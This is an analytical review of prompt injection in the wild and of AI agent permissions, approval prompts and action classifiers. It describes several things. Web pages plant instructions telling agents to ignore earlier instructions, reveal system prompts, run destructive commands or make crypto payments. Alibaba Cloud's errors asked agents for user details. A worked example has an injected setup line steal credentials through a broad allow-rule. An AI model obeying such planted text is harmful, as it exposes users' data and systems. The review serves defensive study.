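Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) began with a search for familiar phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were harmless, because many pages with such phrases are articles about prompt injection. The researchers therefore had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page's own subject, and people checked the results. The remaining passages included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. One page had instructions meant to send agents to a second page that never finishes loading.

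Google found only a few attempts to steal data, all unsophisticated, and one was clearly a website owner's experiment. Some other pages contained commands to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google considered unlikely to work. But when the researchers scanned several versions of the archive, they found that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. This trend is hard to assess because the post gives no absolute counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

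*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) provides the counts that Google left out. Khodayari and three colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 suspicious phrases and added results from two services that scan the internet for connected servers. They checked all 31,206 matches using grouping and manual review, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages.

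Few web pages contain planted instructions. Only the Common Crawl results can be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers searched the other two services specifically for them. In Common Crawl they confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Most of the instances are copies of each other, and 54 templates account for 95 percent of them.

The researchers sorted the instances by apparent purpose, sometimes giving one instance several labels.

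| Apparent purpose | Instances | Websites (hosts) | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this content |
| Identify bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a given word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore instructions and do something else |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
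| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

Website operators themselves placed about four fifths of the instances, mostly to interfere with programs that collect their content. About 70 percent were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments and headers. Only 13 were attempts to steal anything, nine of them targeting the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Another 157 were attempts to run destructive commands. Both kinds mainly targeted customer-support agents, which often have access to customer records and internal systems, so even rare attempts could have serious consequences.

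Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted text works by having 13 models summarise pages in four formats, over 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received a page as plain text complied up to 8 percent of the time. In formats that preserved the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. A plausible reason is that plain text removes the cues that separate a hidden comment from the main article. Many harnesses convert pages to plain text to save tokens, so preserving the structure would be an easy precaution for their teams. But the trials only tested summarising, so they are weak evidence of what an agent would do with a payment tool.

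Both studies are more likely to miss skilled attacks than crude ones. They searched for stock phrases, which might not have appeared in the persuasive email about a restructuring that outside researchers reported to OpenAI. They cover the public web, while an attacker who wants a particular company's data would do better to send an email or a calendar invitation. Common Crawl also omits most social media.

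### Criminal attempts

Other reports from 2026 describe planted text with a clearer criminal purpose. In April, Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covered ten examples that the security company Forcepoint had found on live websites. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani said "the impact scales with AI privilege". *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

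Attackers have also targeted the AI systems that defenders use. A Russia-aligned group put a prompt about nuclear weapons into a malicious script to interfere with AI-assisted analysis of the code, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026). Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* cites research by the security group Unit 42 on a scam website that contained hidden text asking AI systems that review advertisements to approve it. Neither attack required the model to have dangerous tools, because the attackers only needed it to reach the wrong conclusion or fail to reach one.

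Proofpoint also found criminals selling software that generates emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with injected instructions hidden inside. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month. The calendar invitations are the most worrying for product teams, because some calendars add them before the recipient accepts. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings would then read the attacker's text even if the user had ignored the invitation. Proofpoint thinks one of the PDF techniques may not work, because agents might never process the part of the file that contains the text.

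The trade press covered Proofpoint's findings on these tools in August, for instance in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Proofpoint is more cautious than that headline. It calls the tools experimental and says criminals have so far had little reason to change their methods, because tricking people still works very well. Finding such a tool for sale, or hidden text on a page, also does not show that any agent has acted on injected instructions.

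### Demonstrations from the summer of 2026

In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in about ten days. Constantin argued that the same flaw lay behind all four findings, but at least one seems to have a different cause. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that it did not check whether the click was real, so any other extension in the user's browser could fake one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

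This is an ordinary software flaw. An attacker didn't have to plant text or mislead the model, and a developer can fix it by checking where the click came from. But autonomy made it worse. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, because Claude would then read the data silently.

A finding about Amazon's coding agent Kiro is a clearer case of prompt injection. According to The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026), an attacker could put crafted content into a project folder and make the agent leak sensitive data once the user opened the folder and sent the agent a message. A developer could trigger the leak by downloading someone else's project, opening it and asking Kiro to explain it.

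Other findings are harder to classify. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reported that a single phishing link could have let an attacker create malicious agents inside a company's ChatGPT workspace. Phishing is an old attack on people, but here it could have given the attacker an agent that kept working for them. In August, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* described a problem with llms.txt files, which websites use to point language models to their documentation. Researchers found references on 120 domains to names nobody had registered. A criminal could register one of these names, and an agent that followed the outdated reference might install whatever it found there. People also follow dead links, but they might notice something wrong before running the code.

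Teams should keep these categories apart because the remedies differ. A company can fully fix a flaw by adding a missing check or registering an abandoned name, but a model retrained against one injection remains vulnerable to others. Limiting the agent's access helps in both cases. The Instagram takeovers that hackers claimed in June relied on an assistant with too much power over accounts, and also needed no hidden text.

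### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting agents

In the most recent case, Alibaba Cloud sent such instructions to its own customers' agents. In early December 2026, a developer in China was using an AI agent with the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, requests about his servers, databases and bills began to return errors. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that some of the errors contained a long block of English text addressed to the agent.

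The text asked the agent to send back the computer's login name and public IP address, the email address the developer used for code changes, and the project's code repository address. It also asked for the agent's task, operating instructions, limits and tools. It presented this information as technically required to use the service, although the developer's requests needed none of it.

On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud said this was a security measure. By its account, an agent had made requests so often that an automatic rule blocked them and returned the prompt to help distinguish abuse from normal use. The company promised to act in future only when it had firm proof of abuse, and to stop sending agents such text.

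The developer got the prompt again after a single request, which does not fit the explanation about frequent requests, though his earlier activity may have marked his account or machine. One other forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The developer sent nothing back, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

Alibaba Cloud's motive resembles that of the many website owners in the study by Khodayari and colleagues who use injections to identify bots, but customers had good reason to trust Alibaba Cloud. The developer checked the connection and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. A certificate shows who sent a message, but not whether its instructions are safe to follow. A team applying the Rule of Two might well have treated replies from its own cloud provider as trusted and concluded that its agent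 did not have property [A]. For an agent that holds cloud credentials, it seems safer to treat every tool's output as untrusted, even though this makes the rule harder to satisfy.

### Under-reporting

The Cline attack came to light because it ended with a bad release on npm, where anyone can inspect packages. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. The injection three weeks earlier was much harder to notice. The attacker closed the malicious issue after five minutes and changed its title to "user error". On 11 February, after auditing its releases, Cline told Khan that it had found nothing unauthorised. This was true of the releases, but the attacker probably already had the token.

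Theft from a mailbox or a company's files would be even harder to notice because, as in the inbox example, the assistant's actions would look like normal use in the logs. Even when someone notices, the incident may be recorded as something other than prompt injection. The title of Cline's advisory, for example, refers to an unauthorised npm publication, so someone searching titles for prompt injection incidents would not find it.

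But the published record also exaggerates the danger in some ways. Aim Security, Manifold, Proofpoint, Zscaler and Forcepoint all sell security products or services, and headlines tend to describe what an attacker could have done. Proofpoint concedes that the vast majority of reporting on the subject is based on research and speculation rather than observed attacks. If criminals still earn more by tricking people than by prompt injection, the actual damage may be low, not just poorly recorded.

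The evidence is too thin to say how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. Nobody publishes how often deployed agents encounter injections or how often they comply, so we can't calculate a rate of harm per user or per task. The known cases are also skewed towards open-source software, where outsiders can investigate. Bargury could reconstruct the attack on Cline because a public archive had kept a copy of the deleted issue, but no such archive exists for private mailboxes.

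## Who sets an agent's permissions, and how much do they grant?

Cline's maintainers alone decided to give their issue sorter a general shell. With most commercial agents, the vendor chooses the default settings, an administrator at the customer's company can restrict them, and the user can loosen any the administrator hasn't restricted.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes controls at each of these levels in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic picks the mode new sessions start in. An administrator can fix a different mode for the whole organisation, or add actions that the agent should refuse even when an employee requests them. Users can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut and write rules that let particular commands run without an approval prompt. At Garner Health, administrators set one mode for all 550 employees, replacing lists of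 permitted commands that people had maintained by hand.

A company that builds its own agent on someone else's platform becomes responsible for some of the limits a vendor would otherwise set. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Consumer agents tended to have built-in limits, while platforms for building agents, such as Zapier and Salesforce, generally offered guardrails as optional modules. Seven of the 13 business platforms described ways to set up guardrails but documented no sandbox. The Index also notes that the platform cannot foresee every use of its agents and that the customer cannot inspect the model. It is based on public documents, not product tests, so it may omit some existing protections.

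Many agents inherit a person's or a system's credentials, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. If an employee has changed jobs several times and kept access to every old project, an assistant that runs under their account can open all of those projects too, even though nobody decided that it needed to.

### How defaults differ between products and plans

Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy from level 1, where the user makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only watches. They place chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. On business platforms, people configure the agent closely and then leave it to run at levels 3 to 5. On six of these platforms, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an event such as a new email can start the agent with nobody involved. This is convenient for handling enquiries, but it also lets an attacker start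 the agent by sending an email, without waiting for an employee to ask a question.

The table gives some dated examples of what happens if nobody changes the settings.

| Product | Date | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet browser | December 2025 | Continues without asking once the user has given it a task |
| ChatGPT Agent | December 2025 | Asks before sensitive steps such as checkout |
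| HubSpot's Breeze agents, for businesses | December 2025 | Ask before acting, though agents that start automatically can run without approval |
| Claude Code | February 2026 | Asks before each action |
| Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team plans | From 14 August 2026 | An action classifier checks each action |
| Claude Code on Enterprise plans and through the API | August 2026 | Automatic checking is optional |
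| Most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | From late October 2026 | An action classifier checks each action |

In August, Anthropic said it planned to change the Enterprise default within about a month, after giving administrators time to review the change. On 22 October it was still promising to email them before the change. Anthropic argues that its classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do. If that is right, the current Enterprise default is the weaker protection, and the customers with the most formal security reviews are keeping it for longer. The delay does give them control over when their agents start to behave differently.

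A vendor also has to choose one default for people with very different skills. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some users are better equipped than others to judge the risks and more willing to take them. A strict default protects a beginner who never opens the settings, but an expert may find it so irritating that they turn off all the protections at once.

### What users do with the controls

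The best usage data comes from Anthropic and mostly concerns Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Anthropic describes this as trust building gradually, although some users may have been changing a default that never suited them.

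Heavy users may also have been different from the start. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Someone who uses a coding agent that much might have turned off the prompts early regardless of their experience with it.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn here is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic attributes the difference to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. This seems plausible for ordinary mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), or because the agent was slow, stuck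 or doing too much (17 percent).

It is less reassuring for prompt injection, because a user can undo a bad edit after noticing it but can't take back private data the agent has already sent to an attacker. Watching an agent is also harder when it works for a long time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in roughly three months.

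Users also make permission decisions during a task. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 12 percent of the stops were to request missing credentials, tokens or access. A developer who pastes in a credential to keep the work moving gives the agent new access, probably without thinking of it as a permission change.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its API. About 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent of the actions seemed irreversible. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67 percent of calls) than in the simplest (87 percent).

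These figures are rough because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic cannot see everything its customers have built around the model, including any later human review. Claude also classified each call separately, so in the inbox attack, the search for confidential messages would look harmless and reversible, and only the next call would reveal the attack. Even 0.8 percent of this sample is about 8,000 actions.

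Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5 percent had written at least one rule allowing shell commands to run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62 percent of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

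Anthropic published the June figures to promote its new default, so it had a reason to show that the old one was failing. But the figures also reflect badly on a product it had sold with the old default for over a year, which makes them easier to believe. Their main weakness is that they don't separate sessions in a sandbox from sessions on a developer's own machine. This matters because bypassing the prompts is fairly sensible in an isolated environment with no credentials but reckless on a laptop that can reach production systems.

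Frequent interruptions help explain why people do this. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic's economic research, and the old default could interrupt them dozens or hundreds of times a day. The payroll company Gusto adopted the classifier because fatigue with permission prompts was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

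### What a broad allow-rule permits

An allow-rule names a command, or a pattern of commands, that the harness may run without the user's approval. Some rules are narrow, such as permission to list the files in a folder. Others look narrow but allow nearly anything. Anthropic's example is `Bash(python:*)`, where Bash is the shell and the star stands for whatever follows "python".

A user who lets an agent run any command starting with "python" has allowed almost everything that their own account can do. Python is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, so the rest of the command can be a complete program that reads any file the user can read, deletes a folder, connects to a server or starts a different shell command. A similar rule for Node, which runs JavaScript, has the same effect.

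Suppose a developer adds the Python rule because the agent keeps asking for permission to run tests. Later, the agent reads the setup instructions for a library, to which an attacker has added a one-line "compatibility check". The line is a short Python program that reads the developer's cloud credentials and sends them to an outside address. If the model treats it as a normal part of the setup and generates the command, the harness runs it without prompting the developer because it matches the rule. That one rule has given the agent two parts of the lethal trifecta, access to private data and a way to send it out.

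Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command outright and that another 43 percent have interpreter rules like this one. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who have written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, about half of those users have a rule that allows nearly everything. Otherwise, about a quarter do.

A developer could instead allow only the exact command that runs the project's tests. This would bring back some approval prompts, since the agent also uses Python for other jobs. It would also protect less than it appears to, because an agent that can edit the test files can put any code in them and then run the permitted command. A sandbox deals with this better because it limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, regardless of which command started it.

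Under Anthropic's new default, while the classifier is on, the harness ignores any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, but still applies narrower rules. It leaves the user's settings file unchanged, so the broad rules take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode, unless the team has deleted them.

### How far companies let their agents run

Companies that build agents for their own staff or customers are more cautious than Claude Code's heavy users. The most detailed evidence is in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use.

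Of the 60 respondents who gave a number, 68 percent said their agent ran for at most about ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47 percent said fewer than five. Prototypes and research systems ran for more steps. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, developers set the sequence of tasks in advance, so the agent had some freedom within each task but could not choose its own goals. One agent for insurance, for example, always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox.

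Security was seldom the main reason for these limits. The interviewed teams said they limited steps because of the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the model's plans and the time each step takes. They said they put the quality and correctness of the output ahead of security, which they expected as a by-product of a restricted design.

The survey doesn't show exactly how often security was the reason, because none of the five broad categories of challenge that respondents ranked covered security alone. Defending against manipulation came under system integration, together with testing and connecting to old software, while privacy came under compliance and user trust. Of the 29 people who answered, 38 percent ranked technical performance first.

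Some limits that teams adopted for reliability would also reduce the harm from a prompt injection. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses faults in live systems and proposes a plan that engineers carry out. Three teams used sandboxes or simulated environments, and one put a layer of restricted functions between the agent and its production tools. Another team copied each user's access rights to the agent, but found this difficult because the agent could get around the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

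Other limits, such as step caps and read-only access, help less than they seem to. In the inbox example, the agent needed only two more calls after reading the attacker's email, one to search for confidential messages and one to send them. A ten-step limit would not have prevented the theft unless someone intervened before the second call. Read-only access also leaves a gap, because EchoLeak moved data out through a link or image in Copilot's answer without changing anything in the company's systems.

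These teams had reason to care about such gaps, because 69 percent of the systems in the same survey retrieved confidential or sensitive data, though only about 29 people answered that question. Just over half of the systems served a company's own employees. The interviewed teams often started with employees because mistakes did less harm there and someone could correct them quickly. Starting with employees is a good way to find errors, but it does not keep attackers out if the agent reads email or the web. EchoLeak, for example, targeted an assistant for employees.

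Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and events connected with UC Berkeley, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study ended a year ago, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Companies may allow longer runs now that models make fewer mistakes.

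Larger surveys tend to measure adoption instead of permissions. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62 percent of respondents from 1,993 companies said their organisation was at least experimenting with agents. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and Staufer and colleagues caution that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

Permissions were a low priority for the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, but recent trade reporting suggests that managers are now paying more attention to them. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, September 2026) described how chief information security officers were adding guardrails against agents with too much access. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, November 2026) included agent permissions among the challenges that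 seven technology leaders expected in 2027, though seven people are not a representative sample.

### What official bodies and analysts advise

Official advice is stricter than most of this practice. The five-country guidance of May 2026 advises organisations to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and says they can then expand the agent's autonomy. It also warns against broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, TechInformed reports. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency that co-wrote the guidance, named privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the risks.

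Many of the systems in the survey by Pan and colleagues would not have counted as a cautious start by this standard, because they already handled confidential data. The guidance came out after the survey, so those teams were not ignoring it, but they would find it hard to follow now without giving up the product. An agent that prepares insurance approvals has to read medical records, so it cannot start with only non-sensitive data.

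OWASP's December 2025 list of the ten main risks for agentic applications ranks the hijacking of an agent's goal first. The full list, reproduced by the AI testing vendor Giskard (2025), also includes misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privilege, and exploitation of people's trust in agents. The list came with a principle called "least agency", which TechRepublic explains as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

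Least privilege limits what an agent can reach, and least agency complements it by limiting what the agent can do there without asking. An email assistant might need the sending tool for its job and so keep it under least privilege, but under least agency it would still leave drafts for the user to send unless there was a good reason for it to send mail alone. Product teams can therefore limit an agent even when they cannot remove a permission. However, reviewing every message takes the user time, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts whether approval achieves much when people click through it, since it may create only an illusion of oversight.

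In December 2025, the analyst firm Gartner published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* quotes its instruction that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". Gartner objected partly to the browsers' default settings, which it said put user experience ahead of security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that the risks Gartner listed included indirect prompt injection, stolen credentials, sensitive data going to the vendor's cloud and agents booking the wrong flights. Gartner also worried that employees would have the browser complete their security training. It thought that organisations with little tolerance for risk might need to keep the block for longer.

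Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security awareness training, agreed that the default settings favoured convenience but told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last. He recommended assessing the AI service behind each browser and allowing measured use. Unlike an assessment, a ban can be applied immediately and doesn't depend on how well a model resists attacks. But the company gets none of the browser's benefits, and determined employees may use it on their own devices, where the administrator has no control over the settings.

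A ban has also become harder to apply. When Gartner wrote its report, AI browsers were mostly separate programs such as Atlas and Comet. Google Cloud has since announced that Chrome's browsing agent is available to eligible business users in the United States, and Anthropic's agent runs as a Chrome extension. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* argues that companies can easily block a new browser but would struggle to restrict Chrome. Palo Alto Networks benefits from this argument because it sells a competing browser for businesses, but the argument is hard to dispute. Most companies cannot take Chrome away from their staff, so administrators who want to follow Gartner's advice have to control the agent features inside it.

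## Do approval prompts catch dangerous actions?

Most products allow an agent to take some actions freely, forbid others, and require the user's consent for the rest. When the model generates a call that needs consent, the harness shows the user the proposed action and runs it only if the user agrees. In Claude Code's Manual mode, users get such a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

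Teams like approval prompts because a hijacked agent cannot act alone. In the inbox example, a user who had asked only for a summary would see a message sending confidential emails to an unfamiliar address, and could refuse to send it. Nobody would have to recognise the malicious email, and the assistant would keep all its tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that major agent platforms independently arrived at some form of structured human approval. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for instance, offers a plain confirmation and a "return of control", which lets the user change an action's details before it runs.

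Approval prompts protect only against actions that trigger them. The EchoLeak attack needed only an ordinary answer from Copilot, and an assistant that needed approval for every answer would be useless. When an action does trigger a prompt, the prompt protects the user only if they notice that something is wrong.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. In August, the company put the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic thinks that approving so many prompts leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users were more selective when Claude presented a plan for a task, rejecting 39 percent of plans.

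A high approval rate is consistent with careful review, because most of the commands were probably safe. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands, which is more than the real users did. Some of the 3 percent that users rejected were presumably harmless commands they didn't want. The rise from 93 to 97 percent could mean that users became less careful, that the models proposed fewer bad commands, or that the most sceptical users changed modes.

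The comparison with plans is more suggestive, but people have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. They may prefer another approach or notice a missing step, while they have little to disagree with in a command that runs the tests. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that planning together with the agent was one of four ways the developers oversaw it. Many plan rejections may therefore be part of normal collaboration rather than cases where someone caught a danger.

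Approving a plan also does little against prompt injection, since the user normally approves it before the agent has read any untrusted content. For example, a plan to open and summarise eight emails looks harmless when the user approves it, but the eighth email could contain an attacker's instructions.

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber attributed the 93 percent figure to a mismatch between per-action approval and the way people work with agents, not to irresponsible users. That may be right, but finding out what people miss requires showing them actions known to be dangerous.

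### Anthropic's controlled study

Anthropic published a test of this in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

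The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's action classifier, which checks commands automatically, blocked it in 937 of the same cases, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
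| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Reviewers this inattentive would add almost nothing to the classifier. Requiring both the classifier and the testers to approve every command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, and the testers would still have had to answer every prompt.

People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, although Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

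Fatigue within the session also cannot explain most of the failures, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "approve" at work, or they may not have understood the commands. Either way, showing fewer prompts of the same kind would probably not be enough to prevent these approvals.

#### How far to trust the result

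Anthropic paid for the study and used it to justify a new default. It has not published the list of commands, so readers can't easily tell whether they resembled the ones it had used to improve the classifier. The comparison also includes only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Teams need to know the false-positive rate as well, the share of harmless actions the classifier blocks, which the study doesn't provide.

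The testers were probably less careful than usual because they were not working in their own projects, and a deleted folder or leaked password would not have affected them. A developer connected to a real production database has more to lose, but may also be tired and close to a deadline.

To get closer to normal use, Anthropic took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade them for harm the user had not explicitly requested. It found such harm, at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions from accounts that share their data.

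The experiment's main limitation for prompt injection is that the vendor, not an attacker, supplied the commands and inserted them without regard to the task. An injected agent is more likely to propose something that fits the task, such as the "compatibility check" in a library's setup instructions. People would probably catch fewer of these commands than they did in the study, and the classifier might too. The 89 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often injections are caught.

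Willison agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real" but pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11 percent of the commands through. Anthropic continues to recommend that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is sensible if someone makes a few such changes a week and reads each one carefully, but the study gives little reason to expect careful reading from someone who also approves a hundred routine commands a day.

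### What independent studies found

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have repeated the experiment, but two university surveys from autumn 2026 asked developers about their habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, 64 percent of whom said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 percent, which was not statistically significantly different from that of other developers.

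Reviewing code does not protect against an action that leaves no trace in it. For example, a command that uploads a password file can run during a task whose finished code is good. The action developers most often approved without close review was access to the internet, external services or connected tools (36 percent), which an injected agent would use to send data out. The action they least often approved this way was reading secrets and other sensitive files (21 percent). Only 20 percent of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so the rest might have no record of a bad approval.

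Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Seventy percent of them often did so for some type of action, compared with 43 percent of other developers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy users may still differ in ways the survey missed, but the result suggests that telling employees about incidents will not make their approvals much safer.

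In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the agent's speed is wasted when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

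Both surveys recruited volunteers and relied on self-reports, which probably makes people's habits look better than they are. In the initial 12-person study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people were often unaware of their lapses in oversight, and survey respondents can't report lapses they don't notice.

Inattention to security prompts predates coding agents. Salerno and colleagues cite research from 2012 that found users paid limited attention to Android's permission requests and had limited understanding of them. They also cite a 2018 study by Vance and colleagues that used brain imaging, eye tracking and field experiments to follow how people tune out repeated security warnings. Coding agents make the problem harder because the user has to judge whether each new command fits the task.

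Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires. Sending the reviewer more actions makes the system safer up to a point. Beyond that point, the extra requests use up the attention the reviewer needs to catch a dangerous action, and safety falls. This result comes from a mathematical model rather than a trial with users, but it describes a real design risk. A team that adds another prompt after each incident may make all the existing ones less effective.

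### Do fewer, better-informed confirmations work?

Teams could instead save prompts for actions that matter and explain those properly. Developers seem to want this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 percent of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

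The results of the most relevant experiment are only somewhat encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount.

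People who decided on all 18 actions approved 40.3 percent of the unnecessary ones. In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and people decided on the other ten, seven of which were unnecessary. They approved 46.1 percent of the unnecessary ones. Yan did not test the difference between the two percentages, so it may be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people stricter, even though the second group spent about 12 seconds on each decision, compared with 8 in the first.

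A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. All three groups reported a high sense of control. A team that tests its prompts by asking users whether they feel in control could therefore rate a design highly even if it protects users poorly.

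These participants still refused far more often than the testers in Anthropic's study. The plain descriptions and short session may have helped, but the two studies used different people and different actions. Yan's participants had just answered questions about permissions, so they were probably thinking about them. The unnecessary actions were also not attacks. For example, almost nine in ten people in the first group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but hardly dangerous.

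#### Chrome's confirmations

Google's browser agent uses three confirmations of this rarer kind, which Parker described in December 2025. Chrome asks before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical sites, and before it signs in to a site with a saved password, which the model cannot read directly. Before a purchase, payment, message or other consequential step, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask permission or have the user complete the step.

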